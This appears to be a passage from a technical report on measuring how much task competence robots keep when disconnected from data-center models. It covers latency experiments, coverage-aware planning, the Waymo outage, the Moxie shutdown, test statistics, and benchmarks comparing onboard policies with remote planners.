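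Both the current image and training on old features help CloudEdgeVLA succeed despite delays. On the suite that tests different objects, with delays of up to 10 steps, it succeeded 94.2% of the time. Its success rate was 80.6% without the current image and 84.6% without training on old features. OpenVLA-OFT, which has neither, succeeded 3.6% of the time.

The developers also had a real Franka arm put a toy bear in a box. In half the trials, they moved the target by up to 10 centimeters while the arm was reaching. Each entry in the table comes from ten trials.

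| Added round-trip delay | VLASH, target still | VLASH, target moved | CloudEdgeVLA, target still | CloudEdgeVLA, target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% | 0% | 80% | 70% |

Even with so few trials, CloudEdgeVLA's eight successes against none at 1,000 milliseconds are very unlikely to be luck. Its decline from ten successes to eight could easily be due to chance, since two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about half the time. The "onboard" part ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, so the test doesn't show that a battery-powered robot could run it fast enough.

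### Why delay is not disconnection

With a steady delay, the robot's information is always old but new information keeps arriving. If the delay is $d$, the newest feature stays roughly $d$ seconds old. After the link fails at time $t_0$, its age becomes

$$\text{age}(t) \approx d + (t - t_0)$$

and keeps growing. With a one-second delay, the server would receive an image of the bear in the box a second late and could then send a feature for the next object. Without a link, the robot would still have the feature for the bear a minute later, or an hour later.

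CloudEdgeVLA claims robustness only for the delays it tested and warns that a long disconnection can make even the feature's information about the task wrong. According to the paper, a real robot would still need timestamps on its features and a local fallback policy, which the paper did not test.

CloudEdgeVLA kept about 77% of its zero-delay success rate on LIBERO at delays of up to 40 steps. That figure doesn't measure how much competence it would keep without a link, and neither do the delay results from Microsoft and Berkeley. A disconnection test would stop all new features at a chosen moment and record how success changed as the last feature received got older. CloudEdgeVLA might do quite well on the bear task, which has a single goal throughout, but it would probably fail at the first change of goal in a task with several.

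### Planning movement around patchy coverage

Many disconnections last only while the robot is in a particular place, such as a corridor with weak Wi-Fi. A robot that can predict where it will lose the link can request its next instruction before it gets there.

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Osaka, tested this with a simulated wheeled robot. A remote model gives the robot one waypoint at a time, and the robot has to get the next before it reaches the current one. Their planner uses a map of signal strength to choose where the robot should send its next request. The signal there has to be strong enough to upload a camera image. The robot also needs a place farther along its route where it can receive the answer, and it must not get there too early:

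$$t_{\text{travel}} \geq t_{\text{upload}} + t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{download}} + \text{margin}$$

Here $t_{\text{travel}}$ is the time the robot takes to drive from the first place to the second. The planner picks the qualifying place that adds the least travel. Once the robot has sent its request, the planner also discourages routes that pass through weak coverage or get the robot to the waypoint before the answer arrives.

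The simulation used Wi-Fi signals measured in a real building, and a stand-in for the remote model took about six seconds to answer. Liu and colleagues spaced waypoints 5, 5.5 or 6 meters apart and ran each method 55 times at each spacing.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal (5 / 5.5 / 6 m) | Average share of requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at each waypoint, then ask | 42% / 33% / 35% | 44–49% |
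| Ask about every 10 seconds | 78% / 95% / 98% | 7–19% |
| Ask early, without choosing the place | 65% / 78% / 91% | 14–19% |
| Ask early, from a chosen place | 95% / 100% / 100% | under 1% |

The robot that stopped before sending a request did badly because some waypoints had almost no signal. It stood there unable to send its request, and spent an average of about three minutes of each run waiting. Its controller could have driven it out of the dead spot, but had no instruction to move.

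The results probably overstate how well the planner works, because the map it used also determined the simulated signal. In a real building, people and furniture change the signal from hour to hour. The method also depends on gaps being small. At top speed the robot covers the distance between waypoints in 23 to 27 seconds, and if it finds no signal in that time, it holds at the waypoint. Good planning can make a patchy connection almost harmless, but it doesn't help a robot that has lost its connection everywhere, and Liu and colleagues leave local fallbacks to future work. For an assessor, the size of the gap matters relative to how far the robot can get on one instruction.

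### Why Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and cited the incident as an example of the risks when robotaxis lose contact with their remote human assistants.

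Waymo instead attributes the stops to slow answers from its remote assistants. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections until they received a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a later hearing at City Hall, reported that the company had about 70 remote assistants.

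On this account, too few people were available to answer the cars' requests. A backlog can form only if requests arrive, so at least some of the waiting cars must have had a working link. This fits the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Some cars may also have lost their cellular connection, but Waymo's figures don't count them separately.

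Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Many may have done so only after an assistant answered, so the figure doesn't show how many cars could have managed without help. The count also includes stops for ordinary reasons such as traffic jams. Waymo concedes that, without expert review of each stop, it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

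According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now notify its cars of a regional outage, after which they don't need to contact an assistant at traffic lights that have lost power. Waymo evidently believes that the cars can cross these intersections alone and that many of their earlier requests for confirmation were a precaution. The stoppage figures don't show whether the cars cross as safely without confirmation.

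### What Moxie lost when its maker closed

Moxie, a talking companion robot for children, lost its servers permanently. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported in December that Moxie's maker, Embodied, was shutting down and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that Moxie would perform none of its interactive functions offline and that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally.

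The second claim soon proved too pessimistic. Before shutting down its servers, Embodied announced a replacement in its *OpenMoxie Release*. Owners who installed a final update and ran the OpenMoxie software on a home computer could keep using the robot. Embodied said this setup was independent of its own cloud services but didn't specify which language model would generate Moxie's replies, so the robot might still have depended on another company's data center.

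Without a server, a Moxie still couldn't hold a conversation, so it kept almost none of its competence in complete isolation. It kept more with a local server, though Embodied, its maker, published no measurements. Embodied's statement that local operation was impossible applied to the software of December 2024, and new software made it possible within about two months.

### Telling a rule from an inability

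A disconnected robot stops working on its task at whichever of two times comes first:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min(t_{\text{rule}},\ t_{\text{ability}})$$

Measured from the moment a robot loses its link, $t_{\text{rule}}$ is when its link-loss behavior interrupts the task, and $t_{\text{ability}}$ is when it can no longer make progress on its own. With Boston Dynamics' example settings, a Spot robot begins its return after 15 seconds. Someone watching it turn back learns $t_{\text{rule}}$, but $t_{\text{ability}}$ could be 16 seconds or several hours. Boston Dynamics notes that Spot can operate without any such rule, so its owner can remove the rule.

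A robot that keeps moving after the link is lost can seem more competent than it is. A drone that flies on for a few seconds may only be following its last command, and an arm may only be finishing the last chunk of actions it received.

The robot's logs are a good place to start, because they may record whether a timeout fired or the queue of commands ran out. But a log can't show what would have happened without the timeout. To find out, a tester needs to run the same task under three conditions:

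1. with the link working;
2. with the link cut and the normal link-loss behavior on;
3. with the link cut and that behavior off, in an enclosed area with a separate emergency stop.

If the robot stops in the second condition but completes the task in the third, a rule stopped it in the second. Comparing its success rates in the third and first conditions shows how much competence it kept. If it also stands still in the third condition, or keeps repeating its last movement, it lacks something that the data center supplied. That result applies only to the software on the robot during the test, as OpenMoxie shows.

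The tester should cut the link at several points in the task and let each run continue well past the end of the current step. A robot that loses its link halfway through putting a mug in a bin may finish the movement and look fully competent. If the link fails just after the mug lands, the tester can see whether the robot can choose the next object, such as a plate.

Someone who can only watch a hostile robot from a distance, as in a war, can't switch off its link-loss behavior. If the robot stops when it loses its link, it might not stop the next time, because its operator could change the settings. The models its onboard computer could run are a better basis for estimating what it can do without the link.

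## Testing familiar and unfamiliar tasks with onboard models only

Short tasks are the easiest to start with when measuring what a robot can do without its data center. A policy can put a mug in a bin or close a drawer from a single instruction, often in under a minute. The planner contributes little, so the result mostly reflects the policy. A tester can also repeat short tasks often enough to get a usable success rate, which is rarely practical when each attempt takes half an hour.

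### How to run the test

The tester uses the same robot and the same list of tasks in two conditions. In one, the robot works in its normal configuration, over the link it would use in practice. In the other, the tester cuts the link and turns off the robot's programmed response to losing it. It's best to block the robot's traffic at the router, because an "offline mode" in the software may leave some function, such as speech recognition, connected to a server. The tester should also define success and set a time limit before the first attempt.

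Alternating between connected and disconnected attempts helps isolate the effect of the link. If all the connected attempts ran on Monday and all the disconnected ones on Tuesday, a difference in results could also come from something that changed overnight, such as the light or the position of a bumped camera. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes interleaving attempts this way whenever its developers compare models on a real robot.

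*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) adds further precautions in an example where two policies had to pick up an energy bar and place it on a tray. The researchers ran each policy twice from each of 10 starting arrangements, using an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running and hadn't helped train either one. In a disconnection test, a colleague could switch the link on and off in a random order and keep the order secret until the scoring is finished. Jerky movements might still reveal whether the robot is connected, so a second person could score photographs of the final scene.

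Twenty attempts with one mug in one position provide less evidence than twenty with different mugs in different positions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that attempts can be correlated when they share a setup or an operator, or are run back to back. The calculations below assume independent attempts, so they often understate the real uncertainty.

### What 20 attempts per condition can show

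Suppose a robot puts the mug in the bin in 16 of 20 attempts when connected and in 12 of 20 when disconnected. Its retained competence is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around that figure, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For a ratio of two success rates, the usual approximation is

$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_d}-\frac{1}{n_d}+\frac{1}{k_c}-\frac{1}{n_c}}$$

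where $k$ is the number of successes and $n$ the number of attempts, with $d$ for disconnected and $c$ for connected. In the example, the square root is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}-\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{16}-\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.214$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.42, and $e^{0.42}$ is about 1.52. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by 1.52 gives an interval from 0.49 to 1.14. The test therefore can't distinguish a robot that loses half its competence from one that loses none.

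The next table shows how the interval narrows if the success rates stay at 80% and 60%.

| Attempts per condition | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49–1.14 |
| 50 | 0.58–0.98 |
| 100 | 0.62–0.90 |
| 200 | 0.66–0.86 |
| 400 | 0.68–0.82 |

The same formula gives intervals for the tape handover that Pohland and colleagues tested. The Orin's ratio of 0.375 has an interval of 0.19 to 0.76, so it could have lost anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths of the competence. Thor's ratio of 1 has an interval of 0.73 to 1.36, so it may have matched the data-center processor or lost about a quarter of the competence. Raising the lower end to 0.9 would take about 175 attempts per condition, even if both observed success rates were exactly 80%. Showing that a robot loses almost nothing therefore takes much more testing than showing that it loses a lot.

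The approximation fails when the robot never succeeds in one condition. *Physical AI* recommends Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for single success rates near 0 or 1. By the Clopper–Pearson method, a robot that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to 17%.

Robotics tests are often small, which makes their results imprecise. *PerturBot* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded 40% of the time on a single task, plus or minus 30 points, and 42% of the time across five tasks, plus or minus 14 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, notes that when two policies get 20 attempts each and their scores differ by 18 points, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is the better one.

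Combining the results from several tasks reduces the margin of error, but it can hide the fact that a robot keeps all its competence on four tasks and loses it on the fifth. The tester should therefore publish the results for each task as well as the total.

Sequential tests can require fewer attempts because the tester checks the evidence as attempts accumulate and stops once it is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer attempts for the same reliability, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores that give credit for partial completion. Stopping early requires an interval designed for it. If a tester stops an ordinary test when the result looks good and then applies the formula above, the interval will be too narrow.

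### Google DeepMind's June 2025 comparison

*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares Gemini Robotics On-Device, a policy that runs on the robot, with Google DeepMind's flagship VLA and the best earlier onboard model. The flagship is larger and ran mostly in a data center. Gemini Robotics On-Device is the predecessor of On-Device 2.

Nine tasks tested three kinds of generalization, or success under conditions that differ from the training data. Visual tests changed things like the background or lighting, semantic tests changed the instruction's wording, and action tests required new movements, for instance because an object started in a different place. A separate test measured how well the models followed easy and hard instructions, and another measured how well they learned seven new tasks, such as zipping a lunch box, from fewer than 100 examples.

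| Test | Flagship | On-Device | Earlier onboard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization, range over the three kinds | 0.60–0.75 | about 0.52–0.74 | 0.11–0.36 |
| Easy instructions | Highest | Second | Lowest |
| Hard instructions | Highest | Second | Lowest |
| New tasks after extra training | 0.80 | about 0.68 | about 0.53 |

For the instruction results, the announcement gives only the models' order. For generalization it gives ranges, which limit the possible ratio of On-Device's score to the flagship's. On-Device never beat the flagship, so in On-Device's best category, where it scored 0.74, the flagship must have scored 0.74 or 0.75, and the ratio is close to 1. In On-Device's worst category, where it scored 0.52, the flagship scored between 0.60 and 0.75, so the ratio is between 0.69 and 0.87. For the new tasks, the ratio is 0.85.

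The earlier onboard model would have kept at most 60% of the flagship's performance in any category, and possibly as little as 15%. An estimate based on that model would have been badly wrong after a single new release. Estimates of onboard competence need a date, and need updating when a better model that can run on the same computer comes out.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes the two newer models as performing similarly. That description fits On-Device's best category but overstates how well it does in its worst. The announcement directs developers to the flagship for the best results on unfamiliar tasks and complex multi-step instructions. Neither document gives the number of attempts or a confidence interval, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

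### What the comparison leaves out

The June 2025 tests compared the smaller On-Device policy with the larger flagship, so they apply to a robot that uses the flagship while connected and switches to On-Device when the link fails. A robot that always runs On-Device and has a remote planner would lose only the planner, and these tests didn't measure how much the planner contributes.

The model card also advises developers to pair On-Device with a separate reasoning model that can recognize unsafe requests. If that model runs in a data center, disconnection removes a safety check as well as a planner. The robot might then attempt a task it would have refused while connected.

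Google DeepMind chose the tasks and ran the tests, so independent results would help. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest independent effort of this kind, but none of its seven policies was a Gemini Robotics model. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They made 612 of these comparisons and also ran the other five policies on the same tasks, for 4,284 attempts in total.

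Atreya and colleagues used a ranking based on the full set of attempts as their reference. The ranking from blind comparisons alone came closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. A developer's fixed list of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how a policy performs elsewhere. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticizes RoboArena for publishing no confidence intervals.

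RoboArena doesn't measure disconnection either, because all its policies ran on remote servers. Atreya and colleagues found the added delay negligible for tasks in which nothing moves by itself. RoboArena's method would still suit a disconnection test. Evaluators could compare a robot's connected and disconnected configurations in scenes they chose, without knowing which was which.

### What Google has published about On-Device 2

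Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares the new model only with the first On-Device. Both models learned to control two robots that were new to them, the low-cost SO-101 arms and a two-armed robot from Dexmate. The table shows success rates with the least and the most training data per task.

| Robot | On-Device 1 | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 0% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 53.3% |
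| Dexmate | 13.3% → 33.3% | 24.4% → 75.6% |

The card doesn't give the number of attempts, but the SO-101 percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth. If there were 15 attempts, 53.3% is 8 successes, with a 95% Wilson interval of 30% to 75%. Even with so few attempts, the advantage over On-Device 1 is too large to be luck.

Neither the model card nor the launch announcement compares On-Device 2 with Gemini Robotics 2, the full-size VLA released on the same day, and no other published comparison appears to exist. The card describes On-Device 2 as "competitive" with larger models on tasks like those in its training data, but gives no figures. It lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses. Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would control a walking humanoid.

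A figure for the first On-Device model can't fill the gap. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the September 2025 flagship beat it on every kind of generalization, but notes that the comparison is uneven because On-Device came out earlier and had less training data. An assessor may face the same unevenness in practice, since a company can replace a data-center model overnight while a robot in the field may carry an onboard model that is a year old.

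### New objects and scenes

A task can be unfamiliar because it involves a mug the robot has never seen, a job it has never done, or a person who keeps moving the mug to make the robot fail. Any of these can lower both the connected and disconnected scores. If the same onboard policy fails in both conditions, retained competence stays near 1 even though the robot has become less useful. An assessor needs to find out how much the data center helps with each kind of unfamiliarity.

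Several 2026 studies tested VLAs with changed scenes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six models on simulated tasks and changed one thing at a time. On average, the models succeeded 95% of the time with different lighting, 58% with a different camera viewpoint, and 60% with changes to the robot itself. The model that scored best on unchanged tasks fell to 74% across all the changes, behind a model that scored lower on unchanged tasks but averaged 85% across the changes.

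A moved camera is a problem because the policy has learned how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, studied this in more detail by changing only the simulated robot and its setup, introducing faults such as drifting calibration or worn gripper pads. They ran nine VLAs for 500 episodes per condition. Training on altered images didn't protect the models from faults that leave the images unchanged.

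A remote planner probably can't do much about these failures. It can order another attempt, but "put the mug in the dish bin" is already the right instruction, and repeating it doesn't correct the gripper's aim. A robot with an onboard policy should therefore lose little from disconnection when only the objects, lighting or camera have changed. A robot that relies on a larger remote policy could lose more, up to about 30% based on the June 2025 ranges.

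*Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark with 19 kinds of change, includes tests that replace the instruction with random words or remove it. If a robot still completes the task, it is probably repeating what it learned to do in that scene, so success there without a planner doesn't show that it could choose a step for itself.

### New tasks

A robot can depend far more on the data center when the task is new. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 needed detailed coaching to toast a bagel, and a robot coached by a remote model would lose that help if it were disconnected. Newer evidence comes from tests in which a large general-purpose model chooses the movements directly.

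In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra had no training for these tasks. Its average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 specialized policies on the public leaderboard.

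The averages combine kinds of task with very different results. The table shows three of the benchmark's five categories. Its last column shows how much competence a hypothetical robot would keep if it used Astra while connected and DM0.5 when cut off.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 0.07 |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0.36 |
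| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 4.2 |

The imaginary robot would lose almost all its competence on open-ended tasks. Astra solved a task built around an equation in 40% of attempts, while none of the 40 policies succeeded. But the robot would do better without its data center on tasks that need precision. The best specialized policy built a block tower in 79% of attempts, while Astra succeeded in only 2%. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. A sensible developer would use the specialized policy for such tasks even when the link works, which would bring the ratio back to about 1.

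These figures depend heavily on the data-center model. With the same software, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9%, so a robot that relied on it would have lost almost nothing when disconnected. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, but the specialized policies did not. Each attempt allowed up to 100 decisions. At the 7.7 seconds per decision that Astra needed in the RT-Safe simulation, 100 decisions would take about 13 minutes, which is far too long for many real jobs. DM0.5's place on the leaderboard is also not evidence that it would fit on a robot's computer.

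*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports higher scores on the same benchmark for RoboDawn, another system in which a general-purpose model directs the robot. RoboDawn succeeded in 35.7% of attempts with no training on the tasks and 47.2% after a single demonstration. When the limit was 60 commands instead of 240, the success rate after one demonstration fell to 31.2%, so part of the advantage comes from having time to try again.

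Both studies were run in simulation, and neither cut a robot's link to data-center models. But both found that large general-purpose models now add a lot on tasks that specialized policies can't do. An assessor shouldn't assume that a high ratio on familiar tasks will hold on these.

### People who deliberately change the situation

Average robustness scores are likely to overstate how well a robot copes with someone trying to make it fail. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, a random mix of changes would include many that hardly affect the robot, such as different lighting. An opponent would skip those, look for the robot's weakest point, and repeat whatever worked.

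There is little direct evidence. CloudEdgeVLA performed well when its developers moved the target during a reach, but they weren't looking for movements that would make the robot fail. Zhang and colleagues show selected episodes in which Astra detected a disturbance and changed its actions, but they don't report how often this happened or whether Astra did it more reliably than a specialized policy.

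Researchers also study deliberate attacks on VLAs. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a paper on making these models withstand disturbances, cites separate work on their physical vulnerabilities. Such research can show that a policy is easy to fool, but an onboard policy is just as easy to fool with the link working. To measure the effect of disconnection, a tester would have to run the same robot against the same opponent with the link on and off. No published test appears to have done this.

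A safe version could use the table-clearing robot in an enclosed area. The tester would ask a person to stop it from finishing, using only agreed actions such as moving the mug, without telling them whether the robot was connected to the data center. Several sessions would give the person time to learn what works. If the robot's success rate held steady when connected but fell over the sessions when disconnected, the data center was helping it adapt. If both rates fell equally, the connection made little difference.

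### What a disconnected robot can still learn

A robot can adapt in some ways without training. If it misses a mug, an onboard policy can look again and reach for the mug's new position without a link. Robots can also learn from demonstrations. One demonstration raised RoboDawn's success rate by more than 11 points, although Astra did slightly worse overall with demonstrations in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. If the model that interprets demonstrations runs in a data center, a disconnected robot would lose the ability to learn from them unless an onboard model could replace it.

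Lasting changes require training, which alters the model's parameters. According to Parada's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, On-Device 2 typically adapts to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples. People usually record these by steering the robot through the task, which they could do without a connection. Training on the recordings then takes "just a few hours", according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, which doesn't specify the hardware.

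Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK* has commands for uploading data, starting a training job on the Gemini Robotics platform and downloading the finished model. It lists no command for training on the robot. "On-device" therefore describes where the model runs, and the supported way of adapting it very likely depends on Google's servers. A robot cut off halfway through adaptation would keep its recordings and its old model.

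An operator with an openly available policy has more freedom. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a policy with three billion parameters would need about 48 GB, plus space for the images. That could fit in Thor's 128 GB, and methods that train only a small part of the model need less, so memory alone doesn't rule out training on the robot. But Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of one data-center processor, so a job that takes such a processor a few hours could take Thor a day or more, during which the robot could do little else. Training on a local server would be more practical.

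The robot keeps whatever it learned before the link failed. An operator who expects a disconnection can collect examples where the robot will work, train the policy in a data center and load it onto the robot in advance. This makes the prepared tasks familiar, and the robot may need no further training for a short mission. Over weeks or months, the missing updates matter more, as the robot encounters new objects and people learn how it fails.

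## Testing long tasks without the data-center planner

Clearing the table after a dinner party might take 30 steps, each as simple as putting one mug in a bin. In a task this long, the planner has to put the steps in order, detect failures, have the robot try again, and keep track of which items are done, even when the cameras can't see into the bin. A robot cut off from its planner loses all of this unless something on board takes over, so a high score on short tasks is weak evidence of how well it will do on long ones.

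### How small failures add up

If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the robot never corrects a failure, its chance of completing all $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 30-step task only 4% of the time. If a planner detects every failure and triggers one more attempt, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of completing the task then rises to $0.99^{30}$, or 74%.

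| Success per attempt | 30 steps, no retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 29% | 79% |
| 90% | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 95% | 21% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 74% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

Real planners miss some failures. If the planner notices a share $d$ of them, each step with one possible retry succeeds with probability

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

At 90% per attempt, a planner that notices only half the failures brings the 30-step figure down from 74% to 18%.

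All of this assumes independence, meaning that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, which is often false. If a mug is too slippery for the gripper, a retry will probably fail too. A dropped plate can cover the forks and spoil the next step. But clustered failures can also raise the completion rate. If a bumped camera makes the robot fail at everything in one run out of ten, and it succeeds at everything in the other nine, it completes the task 90% of the time, rather than the 4% predicted under independence.

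The same multiplication applies to retained competence. If $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the success rates per step when connected and disconnected, independence gives

$$R_n = \left(\frac{p_d}{p_c}\right)^n$$

If disconnecting a robot lowers its success rate from 99% to 96% per step, it keeps 0.97 of its competence on a one-step task but only 0.40 on a thirty-step task. A tester would need roughly 210 one-step attempts per condition to distinguish 0.97 from no loss.

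### From one object to ten

*LADDER* (2026) presents a benchmark of 145 tasks that tests this arithmetic on simulated robots. Each task has one to ten steps, and each step moves one object to one place. Most of the longer tasks include every step of a shorter task in the same scene and add more. The robots' policies have about three billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

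In one condition, the policy received the whole instruction. In another, a data-center model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, split the instruction into steps, checked the camera images after each attempt and repeated any step that had failed. The last column comes from treating the first condition as the disconnected robot and the second as the connected one.

| Steps | Policy alone | Policy with planner | Retained competence |
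|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 58.4% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0% | 8.3% | 0 |

If each step succeeded independently at the one-step rate, the policy alone would complete five steps 45% of the time and the policy with a planner 33%, both much better than the observed results. The policy alone probably did so badly because it was trained mostly on short demonstrations with a single goal, so even having two goals in an instruction is unfamiliar.

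The planner removed that problem, but the policy kept failing on the same objects, and retries help most when the robot tries something different. Even with a checker that read the true state of the scene from the simulator, the policy completed only 11.1% of five-step tasks. Half of the failed runs completed no more steps after the first 28% of the time allowed, so more time for retries would have helped little.

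The benefit of planning also depended on the kind of instruction. For instructions such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", the policy succeeded 0.6% of the time alone and 39.3% with the planner. For tasks with several identical objects, the rates were 29.7% and 30.5%. Retained competence can therefore be near 0 on one task and near 1 on another with the same number of steps.

Tests on two physical robots, with tasks of up to five steps, showed the same pattern. The policies alone completed 1.2% and 5.6% of the multi-step tasks, and adding planners raised this to between 31.0% and 58.3%.

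The loss is larger if a frontier model chooses the connected robot's movements. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes GPT-Policy, in which a general-purpose model requests one action at a time, such as moving the gripper, and receives the result before choosing the next. With GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Policy completed 62.0% of all the *LADDER* tasks. The onboard policy completed 25.0% with the Gemini planner and about 11% alone. A robot that switched from GPT-Policy to its onboard policy would therefore keep about 0.18 of its competence, or 0.40 if it could also carry a planner as good as Gemini 3.7 Flash.

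These ratios may overstate the loss from disconnection, because GPT-Policy had advantages in simulation that it might lack elsewhere. The simulator gave it exact distance measurements and stopped the clock while each system computed.

### Google's tests with and without a planner

The tasks in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* required more general knowledge. Two kinds of two-armed robot had to carry out eight tasks, such as packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, picking out food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy can't eat, and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. Other tasks required the robot to remember how objects were arranged and later put them back the same way.

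Google DeepMind compared three systems that used the same VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5. In the first, the VLA worked alone and generated short reasoning steps before acting. The other two added a planner, either the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained to reason about the physical world.

The VLA alone reached progress scores of up to 44%. With ER 1.5 as planner, scores were often near 80%, and on the more complex tasks they were nearly double the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner. On any task where the ER 1.5 system reached 80%, the VLA alone therefore scored at most 55% as high. Google DeepMind didn't publish this as a disconnection test and didn't cut any links.

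Progress scores can make a weak system look better than it is because they give credit for partial completion. In the risotto task, each of the three ingredients was worth a quarter of the score, and the last quarter was for avoiding unrelated actions, so a robot that never moved could apparently score 25%. Success rates for the complete task are a better measure of whether a disconnected robot can finish a job.

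The report also sorts the failed subtasks by cause.

| Cause of failure | Planner: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Planner: ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the difference comes from planning. The weaker planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was still a full data-center model, so even replacing a good planner with an adequate one can substantially lower performance, at least on tasks like these. The VLA also failed more often under Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because it received less suitable instructions.

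Three of the eight tasks required a web search. A robot that carried a perfect copy of ER 1.5 would still lose the search when its link failed. To separate the effect of losing search from the effect of losing ER 1.5, a tester could store the necessary facts on the robot and run those tasks again.

### Whether a larger planner helps

Google's June 2025 tests didn't measure what a planner adds to an onboard policy. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues filled much of this gap in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) by testing Gemini Robotics On-Device with different planners on a simulated two-armed robot. The tests covered three categories of five tasks each, with 200 attempts per task and a two-minute limit per attempt.

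The simple planner in the table chose a new instruction at fixed intervals, using only the camera images. The best planner reasoned before answering, checked whether each step had succeeded, and used lessons from earlier attempts.

| Kind of task | Policy alone | Simple planner | Best planner | Retained competence (simple / best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% | 1.00 / 0.89 |
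| Long | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% | 0.62 / 0.38 |
| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% | 0.77 / 0.63 |

The robot lost more competence when it was cut off from a better planner. The best planner had some unfair help, because it received data from the simulator on which objects were touching. On a physical robot without that help, the best setup still placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly, compared with 9 for the simple planner and 3 for the policy alone, though each was tested in only five trials.

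Hu and colleagues then changed only the planner. The next table shows success on the long tasks for three Gemini 2.5 models, from smallest to largest.

| Planner | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 48.7% | 58.2% |
| Flash | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| Pro | Not available | 53.1% |

The smallest planner did best, but gaps of five or six points can reasonably be ignored. The paper reports 52.4% in most of its tables and 58.2% in another for what should be the same setup, Flash with reasoning and a three-step memory. The results do support the conclusion that a larger Gemini planner brought no visible advantage.

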